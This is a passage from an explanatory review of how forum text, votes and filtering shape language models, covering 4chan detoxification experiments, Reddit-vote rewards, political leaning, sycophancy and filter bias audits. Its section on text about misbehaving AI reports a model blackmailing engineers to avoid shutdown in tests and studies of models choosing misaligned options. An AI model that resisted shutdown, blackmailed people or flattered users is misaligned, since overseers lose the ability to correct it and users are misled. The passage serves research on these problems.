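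The table compares the model trained without 4chan text with the one trained with 10%. Toxicity is on a scale from 0 to 100. "RTP" stands for *RealToxicityPrompts*, and the ToxiGen prompts concern 13 groups, including ethnic minorities and disabled people. The loss is the model's average error in predicting ordinary web text, so a higher loss means a worse language model.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, no 4chan | RTP, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
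|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
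| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan text made the model more toxic, as in the other experiments, but the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model when both received any of the treatments. Weak steering reduced the 4chan model's ToxiGen score by about two thirds and the clean model's by an eighth.

Developers rely much more on fine-tuning and preference training than on steering. After fine-tuning, the 4chan model was only slightly less toxic than the clean one, scoring 37.6 against 39.3. The gap was larger after Li and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that uses pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The 4chan model then scored 27.5 and the clean model 38.9.

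Adding more 4chan text helped only up to a point. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose beyond that, although it stayed below the clean model's level. With preference training, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15%. Li and colleagues expect the best share to vary by model and don't recommend anything as high as 25%.

### Why toxic text might help

Li and colleagues argue that a model must be trained on enough toxic text to form a distinct internal representation of it. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If a concept is rare in the corpus, its direction may overlap heavily with others, and pushing the model away from it will disturb those as well.

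For example, suppose the directions for toxicity and informal speech have a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Pushing an activation 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from informality, so the model may become stiff as well as polite. At a similarity of 0.3, the same push moves it only 3 units away from informality.

Li and colleagues first showed this in a toy model that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. They measured each pattern's entanglement, the highest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other pattern's. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. Adding examples of these patterns lowered their entanglement towards the average for the others, about 0.8.

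The evidence from the real models is more modest. Probes on the model with 25% 4chan text detected toxicity more accurately than probes on the clean model, but only by about one percentage point on average. The 4chan model also had more heads with very accurate probes. That could matter a lot, since steering uses only the best 30 of the 384 heads, but the experiment doesn't show that those heads caused the improvement. The explanation is plausible and fits the results, but it hasn't been established.

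### What it costs

Steering makes a model worse at predicting text, and strong steering harms the 4chan model more than the clean one. The 4chan model's loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct next token fell from 7.3% to 4.0%. Its ToxiGen score of 2.6 is impressive, but the steering that produced it also badly weakened the model.

A fairer comparison is between models with similar loss, such as the 4chan model with medium steering (2.85) and the clean model with strong steering (2.88). The 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The results for weak steering and preference training are more convincing, because there the 4chan model was less toxic on both tests and lost very little quality.

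Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated adversarial prompts. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one. The difference of 15 prompts could easily be chance.

### Does the result apply to Reddit and larger models?

This experiment probably does not justify adding abusive forum posts to a training corpus. The models had about a billion parameters and were trained on fewer than 26 billion tokens, while Dolma alone has about three trillion. Perspective scored all the output and may have missed politely worded bigotry, including on ToxiGen, where many prompts are hostile without being rude.

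4chan is also a poor substitute for Reddit. Li and colleagues chose it because they wanted almost completely toxic text. Reddit's abuse is mixed with advice, jokes and arguments, and even the Reddit documents that failed Dolma's filter consisted mostly of sentences that weren't clearly toxic. Nobody knows whether a model trained on that mixture would represent toxicity as distinctly.

The experiment also lacked a control for the extra text. The 10% model was trained on about two billion more tokens than the clean one, all from a forum. Without a comparison model trained on two billion extra tokens of polite forum conversation, it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from toxicity. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that toxicity does matter for recognising toxic text, since non-toxic Reddit sentences didn't improve OLMo's ability to do so.

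Because of C4's blocklist, the clean model was trained on unusually little toxic text. A model trained on a corpus such as OpenWebText may already have whatever benefit toxic text provides. If so, Li and colleagues' result is an argument against removing all toxic text, but it gives developers with ordinary web corpora little reason to add more.

No one seems to have repeated the experiment on a much larger model, but a newer study is relevant. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, over 20 times as much text as Li and colleagues used. They compared models trained only on safe text with models also trained on treated versions of harmful text. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to go along with harmful prompts.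 The safest base models started with safe text and received the treated text after 20% or 60% of pretraining.

This supports the idea that a model benefits from knowing about harmful material, but it doesn't support training on raw abuse. Sam and colleagues had another model rewrite harmful passages to explain why they were dangerous, and turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. A developer could follow their approach without including any unedited 4chan posts. They also measured compliance with harmful requests, which is a different problem from insulting people.

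*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that text from the last stretch of pretraining can still affect a model after post-training. The researchers ended pretraining with either safety-related text or ordinary web text, then gave all the models the same fine-tuning and preference training. On one set of unsafe requests, this later training reduced refusals by 35.7 points in the models given safety text and by 51.2 points in those given ordinary web text.

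Better steering may also make added toxic text unnecessary. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) describes a method that reduced the toxicity rate on a set of online comments from 8.42% to 0.06% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 5.92% to 0.58% for Qwen2.5 3B, using both models as their developers had released them. Llama's predictions became moderately worse, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rising from 17.9 to 21.1. Cruder steering can do much more damage, even in a larger model. In tests for *CausalDetox* (2026), going from the mildest to the strongest setting cut Llama 3 8B's toxicity score on a set of implicitly hateful prompts from 0.26 to 0.10 but raised its perplexity from 13 to 78.

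Whichever method a developer uses, the finished assistant can become toxic again. Earlier studies, which Li and colleagues built on, found that post-training tends to bypass the parts of a model that produce toxic text, leaving them in place. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini, a commercial assistant, threatened to kill a user for voting after researchers fine-tuned it on Dolly, a general-purpose collection of instructions and answers. The original assistant had not done this. The fine-tuned version still refused most harmful requests, so a test that only counted refusals would have missed the change.

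## What else can forum text teach a model besides toxic language?

Forum text can change a model's political leaning, or make it more likely to agree with an offensive remark, without adding swearwords to its output. A toxicity classifier would miss both changes. Reddit's votes can also affect a model, because developers use them to decide which text to keep or reward, and the people who vote don't represent the public as a whole.

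### Whose votes count

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 American adults between January and June 2026 and found that 25% use Reddit. The share varies a lot between groups.

| | Higher use | Lower use |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 40% of people aged 18 to 29 | 6% of people aged 65 and over |
| Education | 36% of college graduates | 12% of people who stopped at high school or earlier |
| Household income | 36% at $100,000 or more | 16% below $30,000 |
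| Home | 29% in suburbs | 16% in rural areas |
| Party | 32% of Democrats and people who lean that way | 20% of Republicans and people who lean that way |
| Sex | 27% of men | 23% of women |

Reddit's users were even less typical when OpenAI collected the links for WebText, which end in December 2017. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, cite figures from 2016, when 71% of users were male and 59% were under 30. The 2026 survey suggests that only slightly more than half of American users are now men. A corpus selected by old votes therefore reflects the preferences of a user base that Reddit no longer has. But surveys of users are only a rough guide to those preferences, because a few people may cast most of the votes, and many of them live outside the United States.

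Reddit users mostly upvoted links to professional journalism. In OpenWebText, 1% of the domains supply 75% of the documents, and the BBC and The Guardian supply the most. Quality classifiers trained on such pages can then favour similar pages across the rest of the web.

Gururangan and colleagues tested this by rebuilding GPT-3's quality classifier from OpenAI's description and running it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. They then used a regression to estimate how a school's average score depends on its size and surroundings. Suppose two schools are alike except that one has 2,000 pupils and is in an entirely urban county, in an area where homes cost $800,000 and 60% of adults have degrees, while the other has 500 pupils and is in an entirely rural county, in an area where homes cost $200,000 and 20% of adults have degrees. The regression predicts that the urban school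 will score about 12 points higher on a 100-point scale. The rural location alone accounts for more than half of that difference.

These factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and an article's subject can affect its score more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and elections scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, while using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The classifier didn't distinguish between reliable and unreliable news sites, so it would not have helped remove the unreliable sites in WebText.

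This classifier's examples of good text also included Wikipedia and books, so the experiment can't show how much of the bias came from Reddit users' links. Newer classifiers trained on r/ExplainLikeImFive may score text quite differently, especially text that uses "I" and "you". Gururangan and colleagues did not train a language model on the selected text, so they could not measure whether such a model serves rural or poorer users worse.

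### Political leaning

There is more direct evidence that forum text can change a model's political leaning. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a model that fills in missing words) on six collections of similar size: left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist text, each from both news sites and Reddit. They first removed posts that a classifier marked as hateful, to test the effect of fairly clean text.

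The researchers measured the result with the political compass test, which asks whether respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements, such as the claim that mothers' first duty is to be homemakers. The test gives a social score and an economic score, each from −10 (liberal or left-wing) to 10 (conservative or right-wing). The researchers had RoBERTa fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities it gave to words such as "agree" and "oppose".

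Text from left-leaning subreddits moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most of the other shifts were small, and training for longer on more text didn't push the model to either extreme. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points, compared with 0.64 for news. News had the larger effect on the economic score, moving it by 0.90 points, compared with 0.61 for Reddit. Feng and colleagues suspect these differences arise because people on social media argue more about culture than about economics.

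The shift also affected hate speech detection. Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa on the same labelled examples and compared how well each detected hate speech against different groups.

| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning Reddit | Left-leaning news | Right-leaning news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.8 | 88.0 | 89.9 | 88.8 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.0 | 88.4 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
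| Women | 87.4 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 86.4 |
| Christians | 87.7 | 87.7 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| White people | 85.1 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| Men | 86.2 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 86.9 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate against minorities and right-leaning models are better at detecting hate against dominant groups such as men and white people. Among the Reddit versions, though, the left-leaning one scored 2.5 points higher on hate against men. Most of the differences are only a point or two, but a moderation system built on the right-leaning Reddit version would probably miss slightly more abuse of Black and LGBTQ+ people, even though its developers had tried to remove hateful posts from the pretraining text.

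The political variety may also be useful. When Feng and colleagues combined the partisan versions into one detector, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and harmless text) was 90.2%, compared with 88.8% for the best single version. But they compared it only with single models, and combining several models often improves accuracy whatever their politics.

None of this shows that Reddit is responsible for the left-leaning answers many chatbots give, because ordinary web pages and post-training can evidently produce the same imbalance. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify samples from several training datasets. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in Dolma 3, Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, which has no separate Reddit source. The ratio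 was 2.3 in RefinedWeb, another corpus of web pages, and 2.6 in the Pile. It was highest, at 6.3, in the example answers the Allen Institute used to fine-tune Olmo 3.

Ceron and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.88 between the positions in the training data and the positions the models took on eight policy issues. This fits Feng and colleagues' results, but Ceron and colleagues did not change the data to test whether the models' positions would change too. The positions in the pretraining corpora were also very similar, so comparing the corpora gives little evidence of how a different mix of data would affect a model.

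### Agreement with offensive remarks

DialoGPT's tendency to agree with offensive comments probably came from the way people reply on Reddit. *Just Say No* suggests that users who dislike an offensive comment often don't respond to it, so the replies come disproportionately from people who agree. A model trained to predict those replies learns that an insult is often followed by approval.

DialoGPT's developers tried to prevent offensive output by removing threads that contained offensive phrases. This reduced the swearing. Only 3% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained a word or phrase from a list of profanities, compared with 40% for GPT-3 and 66% for Reddit users. But the filtering didn't stop DialoGPT from agreeing with other people's offensive comments.

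Facebook pretrained a chatbot called Blender on 1.5 billion Reddit threads, then trained it on about 5,000 polite conversations between paid workers. In *Just Say No*, people judged the replies that Blender and two versions of DialoGPT gave to 250 threads ending with an offensive comment.

| Model | Offensive replies | Replies that agreed | Replies that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% | 7.2% |
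| Blender | 13.6% | 26.0% | 14.4% |
| DialoGPT after more training on safe, neutral replies | 18.4% | 17.2% | 8.4% |

Blender was about half as offensive as DialoGPT but agreed slightly more often, with openings such as "I know right?". The difference in agreement is only 12 replies and could be chance, but the polite conversations did not remove the habit of agreeing. They may even have encouraged it, since some were meant to teach empathy and agreeing is an easy way to sound empathetic.

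Developers post-train current assistants much more heavily than these chatbots, using preferences and rewards as well as examples. This probably makes assistants less likely to endorse an open insult, but it can also make them more agreeable in general. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined a 52-billion-parameter assistant during reinforcement learning, which trains a model to write replies that earn high rewards. The assistant became more likely to adjust its feedback and answers to suit the user's views, though there was no clear trend in how often it repeated users' mistakes. DialoGPT's rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often an assistant in 2026 endorses a bigoted remark.

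Training on Reddit conversations also appears to help a model recognise offensive comments. *Just Say No* turned DialoGPT into a detector of such comments and compared it with one based on Google's BERT. On the opening post of a thread, which has no earlier conversation for context, DialoGPT scored 0.74 and BERT 0.60 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses. The paper attributes the difference to DialoGPT's training on Reddit, although the two models also differ in design.

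### Votes as a reward

A model could also learn Reddit users' tastes from their votes without reading their comments. Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, tested this in three steps:

1. They collected about 400,000 comments from 14,000 subreddits and labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of its parent comment's. A reply to a comment with 50 points needed 20, for example.
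2. They trained a reward model to predict that label from the text of the conversation. It was right for 71% of comments it had not seen before.
3. They had six language models write replies to prompts, scored the replies with the reward model, and trained the language models to write more replies of the kind that scored well.

An earlier reward model, from *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022), gave 10 points to a reply it predicted would get a positive vote, and 0 to any other. Its developers ignored the size of the vote because large subreddits produce much higher totals than small ones. Scott and Roberts's 40% rule deals with the same problem by comparing comments within a thread.

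They trained two versions of each language model with the same reward model. One version received prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and the other received Reddit conversations. The UltraChat version was given no Reddit comments at this stage, so anything it learned from Reddit during this training must have come through the reward. The conversations are therefore the likely cause of a problem that appears only in the Reddit version, while the votes are a more plausible explanation if it appears in both.

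The table gives scores for toxicity and for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Lower is better for toxicity, and higher (less negative) is better for TruthfulQA.

| Model | Toxicity, original | Toxicity, ordinary chat | Toxicity, Reddit | Truthfulness, original | Truthfulness, ordinary chat | Truthfulness, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.070 | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
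| Falcon 7B | 0.068 | 0.038 | 0.078 | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| Llama 8B | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.093 | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.028 | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.071 | 0.053 | 0.037 | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.057 | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

With ordinary chat, toxicity fell in five of the six models and barely changed in the sixth, Llama. With Reddit conversations, it rose in three models and fell in the other three. A reward based on Reddit votes therefore doesn't necessarily make a model abusive, even though some abusive comments get many votes.

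Scott and Roberts report that truthfulness fell in every condition, but their figures show that it fell in all six models only with ordinary chat. With Reddit conversations, it rose in the three Pythia models. Two of those rises look suspicious because Pythia 1B and Pythia 70M had almost the same score after training (−5.436 and −5.435), although Pythia 1B is about 14 times the size. Perhaps the training damaged both models in the same way, in which case their low toxicity may not be an improvement either.

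Truthfulness fell even without Reddit conversations, so Scott and Roberts plausibly conclude that the votes themselves favour popular answers over true ones. They also checked whether the models had forgotten facts, but scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell by no more than three percentage points. However, they did not train a model on ordinary chat with a reward from another source, so the fall in truthfulness could come from reward-based training in general, and the fall in toxicity could come from UltraChat's polite prompts.

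The Reddit version is also a weaker test of exposure to Reddit text than it may seem. The models read Reddit comments as prompts, but the training rewarded or discouraged their own replies. They were not trained to predict the comments, which is the step that caused most of the harm when Wang and colleagues trained OLMo on toxic Reddit documents.

Reddit users often upvote people who agree with them, so Scott and Roberts expected that these votes might also teach a model sycophancy. A lower score in this table means less sycophancy.

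| Version | Falcon 1B | Falcon 7B | Llama 8B | Pythia 70M | Pythia 1B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.482 | 0.470 | 0.998 | 0.001 | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.383 | 0.355 | 1.011 | −0.011 | −0.012 | −0.010 |
| Reddit | 0.182 | 0.210 | 1.103 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The votes did not clearly increase sycophancy. With ordinary chat, sycophancy fell in every model except Llama, but with only six models the result was not statistically significant. Reddit conversations had no consistent effect. They more than halved the scores of the two Falcon models and raised those of the others. Llama's results need extra caution throughout, because Scott and Roberts built their reward model from a smaller Llama, and a reward model's quirks may be easier to exploit when the model being trained is related to it.

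The hoped-for benefits were small. All six models got better at recognising humour with both kinds of prompt, and the largest gain was from 0.498 to 0.527, for Falcon 1B with Reddit conversations. Guessing would score about 0.5 if half the test items were jokes, so none of these models is good at recognising humour. Five of the six also got better at recognising sentiment after training on ordinary chat. Stereotyping fell overall in the ordinary-chat versions, but racial bias didn't, and Scott and Roberts suspect that the reward model had learned it from Reddit.

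Scott and Roberts also tried giving the reward model each comment's subreddit and time of posting. This made it better at predicting votes but less useful for training. Falcon 1B's toxicity rose to 0.100 and its sycophancy to 0.593, both higher than before any training. They think the reward model had learned shortcuts, such as which subreddits have users who upvote generously, that predict votes without identifying good replies.

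Selecting text by popularity may cause problems even without a reward model. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four assistants on posts from Twitter (now X). They trained some versions on posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, and others on the same amount of text from posts of more than 100 tokens with no response.

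| Llama 3 8B | Original | After long, unpopular posts | After short, popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on hard science questions, with written reasoning | 77.2% | 72.1% | 57.2% |
| Risk score on a set of harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |

Even the long posts did some harm, but the short, popular ones did much more, often because the models skipped steps in their reasoning. Xing and colleagues found that popularity predicted the damage better than length did, but they caution that the result may not apply to other platforms. Dolma requires Reddit comments to have at least 500 characters, which would exclude nearly all posts as short as the popular ones in this experiment. The study is a good reason to test karma thresholds in the same way, but it doesn't show that they do this kind of damage.

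### Text about misbehaving AI

Web text also contains many descriptions of AI systems, including novels about murderous computers, news stories and research on deception. A model that learns to predict this text may learn that AI systems lie and resist being switched off. When a developer then tells the model it is an AI assistant, it may produce text that fits those descriptions.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM. They kept the text about AI for one model and used a list of terms to remove most of it for another. For the other two, they kept it and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

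They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as secretly building a successor loyal to the model rather than to its developers. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the main set of scenarios, but not those in a separate held-out set.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
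|---|---|---|
| Left in | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Left in, with stories of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Left in, with stories of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the web text about AI made a clear difference on both sets. This is the most relevant result here because that text came from the real web. The evidence that extra stories of bad behaviour do harm is much weaker. Random choice would give 50%, so 51% is hardly a preference for bad behaviour, and the stories had no effect on the held-back questions. Stories of good behaviour had by far the largest effect.

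Some of the difference survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained assistant made misaligned choices 34% of the time if Tice and colleagues had left the web text in and added no stories, and 9% if they had also added stories of good behaviour. The assistant pretrained on extra stories of bad behaviour did better than the one without them, much as 4chan posts made Li and colleagues' models easier to detoxify. However, Tice and colleagues tested only one model per condition, and choosing between two written options is far easier than behaving well over a long task.

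In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Anthropic believes the original source of this behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (quoted in Euronews, 2026).

The company's technical account is more cautious. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat and didn't prepare it to act on its own with software tools. They think that in this unfamiliar setting it fell back on expectations from pretraining, which most likely came from science fiction. As evidence, they report that the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended values, along with stories about well-behaved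 AI, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

That shows stories can improve the behaviour, but not that stories caused it. Kutasov and colleagues did not compare Claude with a model pretrained without science fiction. Tice and colleagues did remove such text, but their filter removed novels, news, research and any forum threads about AI together, 9.3% of the corpus in total. To find out whether Reddit discussions contribute, someone would have to remove only those threads.

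## What is gained and lost by filtering harmful text out?

Filtering toxic text out of a corpus makes a base model less toxic, as Longpre and colleagues found with C4. But every common filter also discards harmless writing and lets some abuse through, and the mistakes affect some groups more than others. The word list used to filter C4, for example, removed text in African American English almost seven times as often as text in white-aligned English.

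### How the main filters work

A word blocklist removes any sentence or document that contains a listed word. It takes little computation, and anyone can read the list. A source blocklist removes everything from certain websites or subreddits. A toxicity classifier scores each sentence or document, and the developer removes those above a threshold. A model-based judge is a large language model that classifies each text as one to keep or remove.

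Suppose a forum user writes that a man on a bus called her grandmother a racial slur, and she spells out the slur. A word blocklist removes her sentence, and a classifier probably does too, because the slur dominates the score. A good judge would keep it. Another user writes that people from a certain country are born dishonest. The word blocklist keeps that sentence, the classifier may score it low, and the judge is the most likely to catch it. A source blocklist would either keep or remove both comments if they appeared in the same subreddit.

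The quality of a source blocklist depends on the rule for adding a source. To build the blocklist for Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues merged several lists of banned subreddits and added every subreddit where more than 10% of posts had a "not safe for work" tag. A subreddit just above that threshold also loses its untagged posts, which make up almost 90% of the total. A hostile subreddit can stay in the corpus if Reddit hasn't banned it and its users rarely post adult material.

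Judges can consider context, but they cost much more per page and still make mistakes, as GPT-4o did with hateful pages in Mendu and colleagues' audit. One compromise is to use a judge only for doubtful cases. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit for cleaning post-training data. A classifier first gives each example six toxicity scores. In the sample settings, the toolkit accepts an example if its highest score is below 0.1, rejects it if that score is above 0.5, and can send anything in between to a language model. For clinical, legal or social science text, the paper recommends raising the lower limit to 0.2, because such text often discusses sensitive subjects without being toxic.

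### Choosing a threshold for Dolma

Soldaini and colleagues tested Dolma's hate and "not safe for work" classifiers on the web text at two thresholds, one a thousand times higher than the other.

| Threshold | Share of web text removed | Benchmark results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.5–7.3% | Generally worse |
| 0.0004 | 29.1–34.9% | Generally better |

For example, "Only an idiot would buy this boiler" might score 0.97, "This boiler is ugly as sin" 0.02, and "Close the valve first" 0.0001. The higher threshold removes only the first sentence, and the lower one removes the first two.

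Soldaini and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.4 because they needed enough text for a corpus of two to three trillion tokens, even though the stricter threshold gave better results. They were surprised by how little their filters for quality, toxicity and duplication overlapped. The less filters overlap, the more text they remove in total. Three filters that each remove 30% of a corpus leave 70% of it if they all remove the same text, but only 10% if no two remove the same text. By a rough calculation, the stricter threshold would have cut Dolma's 2.28 trillion tokens of web text to about 1.6 or 1.7 trillion.

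The better results don't show whether the stricter filter would make a model less abusive, because the benchmarks tested general abilities such as answering questions and common-sense reasoning. Hate and pornography can't make up a third of the web, so the stricter threshold probably worked partly as a quality filter, removing spam and careless writing. The test models were also small, and Soldaini and colleagues stopped training them at 150 billion tokens. That is far less text than either filter left, so running short of text, the main drawback of strict filtering, could not affect the comparison.

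The Dolma team planned to start later versions from more raw web text and filter it more strictly. This works well for web pages, since Common Crawl has plenty more. It doesn't work as well for Reddit, because a developer without a licence can't easily replace what a strict filter removes.

### C4's list of rude words

C4's developers removed every document that contained a word from a public list originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues examined the result by comparing C4 with a version made without this step.

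The list removed 30 million of the 395 million documents (8%), which contained 21% of the tokens. The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the others, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, and only 31% were in groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

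Of the identities checked, sexual orientations were the most likely to be filtered out. In a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sample may therefore have deserved removal, but the blocklist also removed discussions of same-sex marriage and relationships.

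The differences between dialects are larger. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. These figures are approximate because the software that identified the dialects was trained on tweets, which are written differently from web pages. The list is also not the main reason African American and Hispanic-aligned English are rare in C4. Documents in African American English make up 0.07% of the filtered corpus, and restoring the removed ones would raise that to only about 0.11%.

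Dodge and colleagues recommended against word blocklists for web corpora, but some developers still use milder versions of C4's rules. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model whose filter drops individual lines that contain certain keywords too often, so that a single word doesn't remove a whole document.

### Seven filters on the same web pages

C4's list is an old and crude filter, so its faults may not apply to newer filters. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 pages. They located mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and measured how many of these mentions each filter removed. Their "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

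| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, another classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
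| Quality classifier based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The first five filters are meant to catch harmful text. Across ten comparisons of women with men of the same origin, women lost more mentions to these filters in nine and the same in the tenth. This is partly because of pornography. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women in the removed text, and Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad. The study covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, so it doesn't measure how the filters treat text by or about ordinary forum users.

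The filters often flagged different sentences as harmful. profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Two developers could therefore both report removing toxic text but have removed mostly different sentences.

The quality classifiers did not remove harmful text at a higher rate than other text. The one based on OpenWebText, whose pages Reddit users had linked to, kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the other filters had flagged, so the share of flagged sentences in the text rose by about a quarter. This is probably because journalism and fiction contain more violence and swearing than the product pages and adverts that such a classifier discards. The result fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that a quality filter did not reduce toxic output.

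### The June 2026 audit

Developers can also block harmful text after training by using guardrails, which are models that check an assistant's prompts and replies. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails on Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin. One filter, HateBERT, is Google's BERT trained further on posts from subreddits that Reddit had banned for abuse.

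The table shows how often each system flagged sentences about different groups. The percentages are shares of the sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, not of all sentences about the group.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
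| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

C4's list and all three guardrails flagged transgender people and women more often than the comparison groups. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the systems flag marginalised groups too often, but their figures for Hatebase, HateBERT and Dolma's classifier don't support this conclusion for transgender people.

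Dolma's similar rates don't prove that its classifier is fair either. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences about each of two groups. The filters together flag 200 sentences about the first group and 600 about the second, and Dolma's classifier flags 40 and 120 of these. Its rate in the audit would be 20% for both groups, although it had flagged three times as many sentences about the second. A fair test would measure the share of all sentences about each group that the classifier flags.

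The most extreme result was for sentences about Central America. C4's list flagged 99.3% of them and Llama Guard 95.9%, while Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. Rates so close to 100% suggest that many of the sentences came from similar pages, perhaps sexual adverts, so the results may not reflect how the systems treat ordinary writing about the region.

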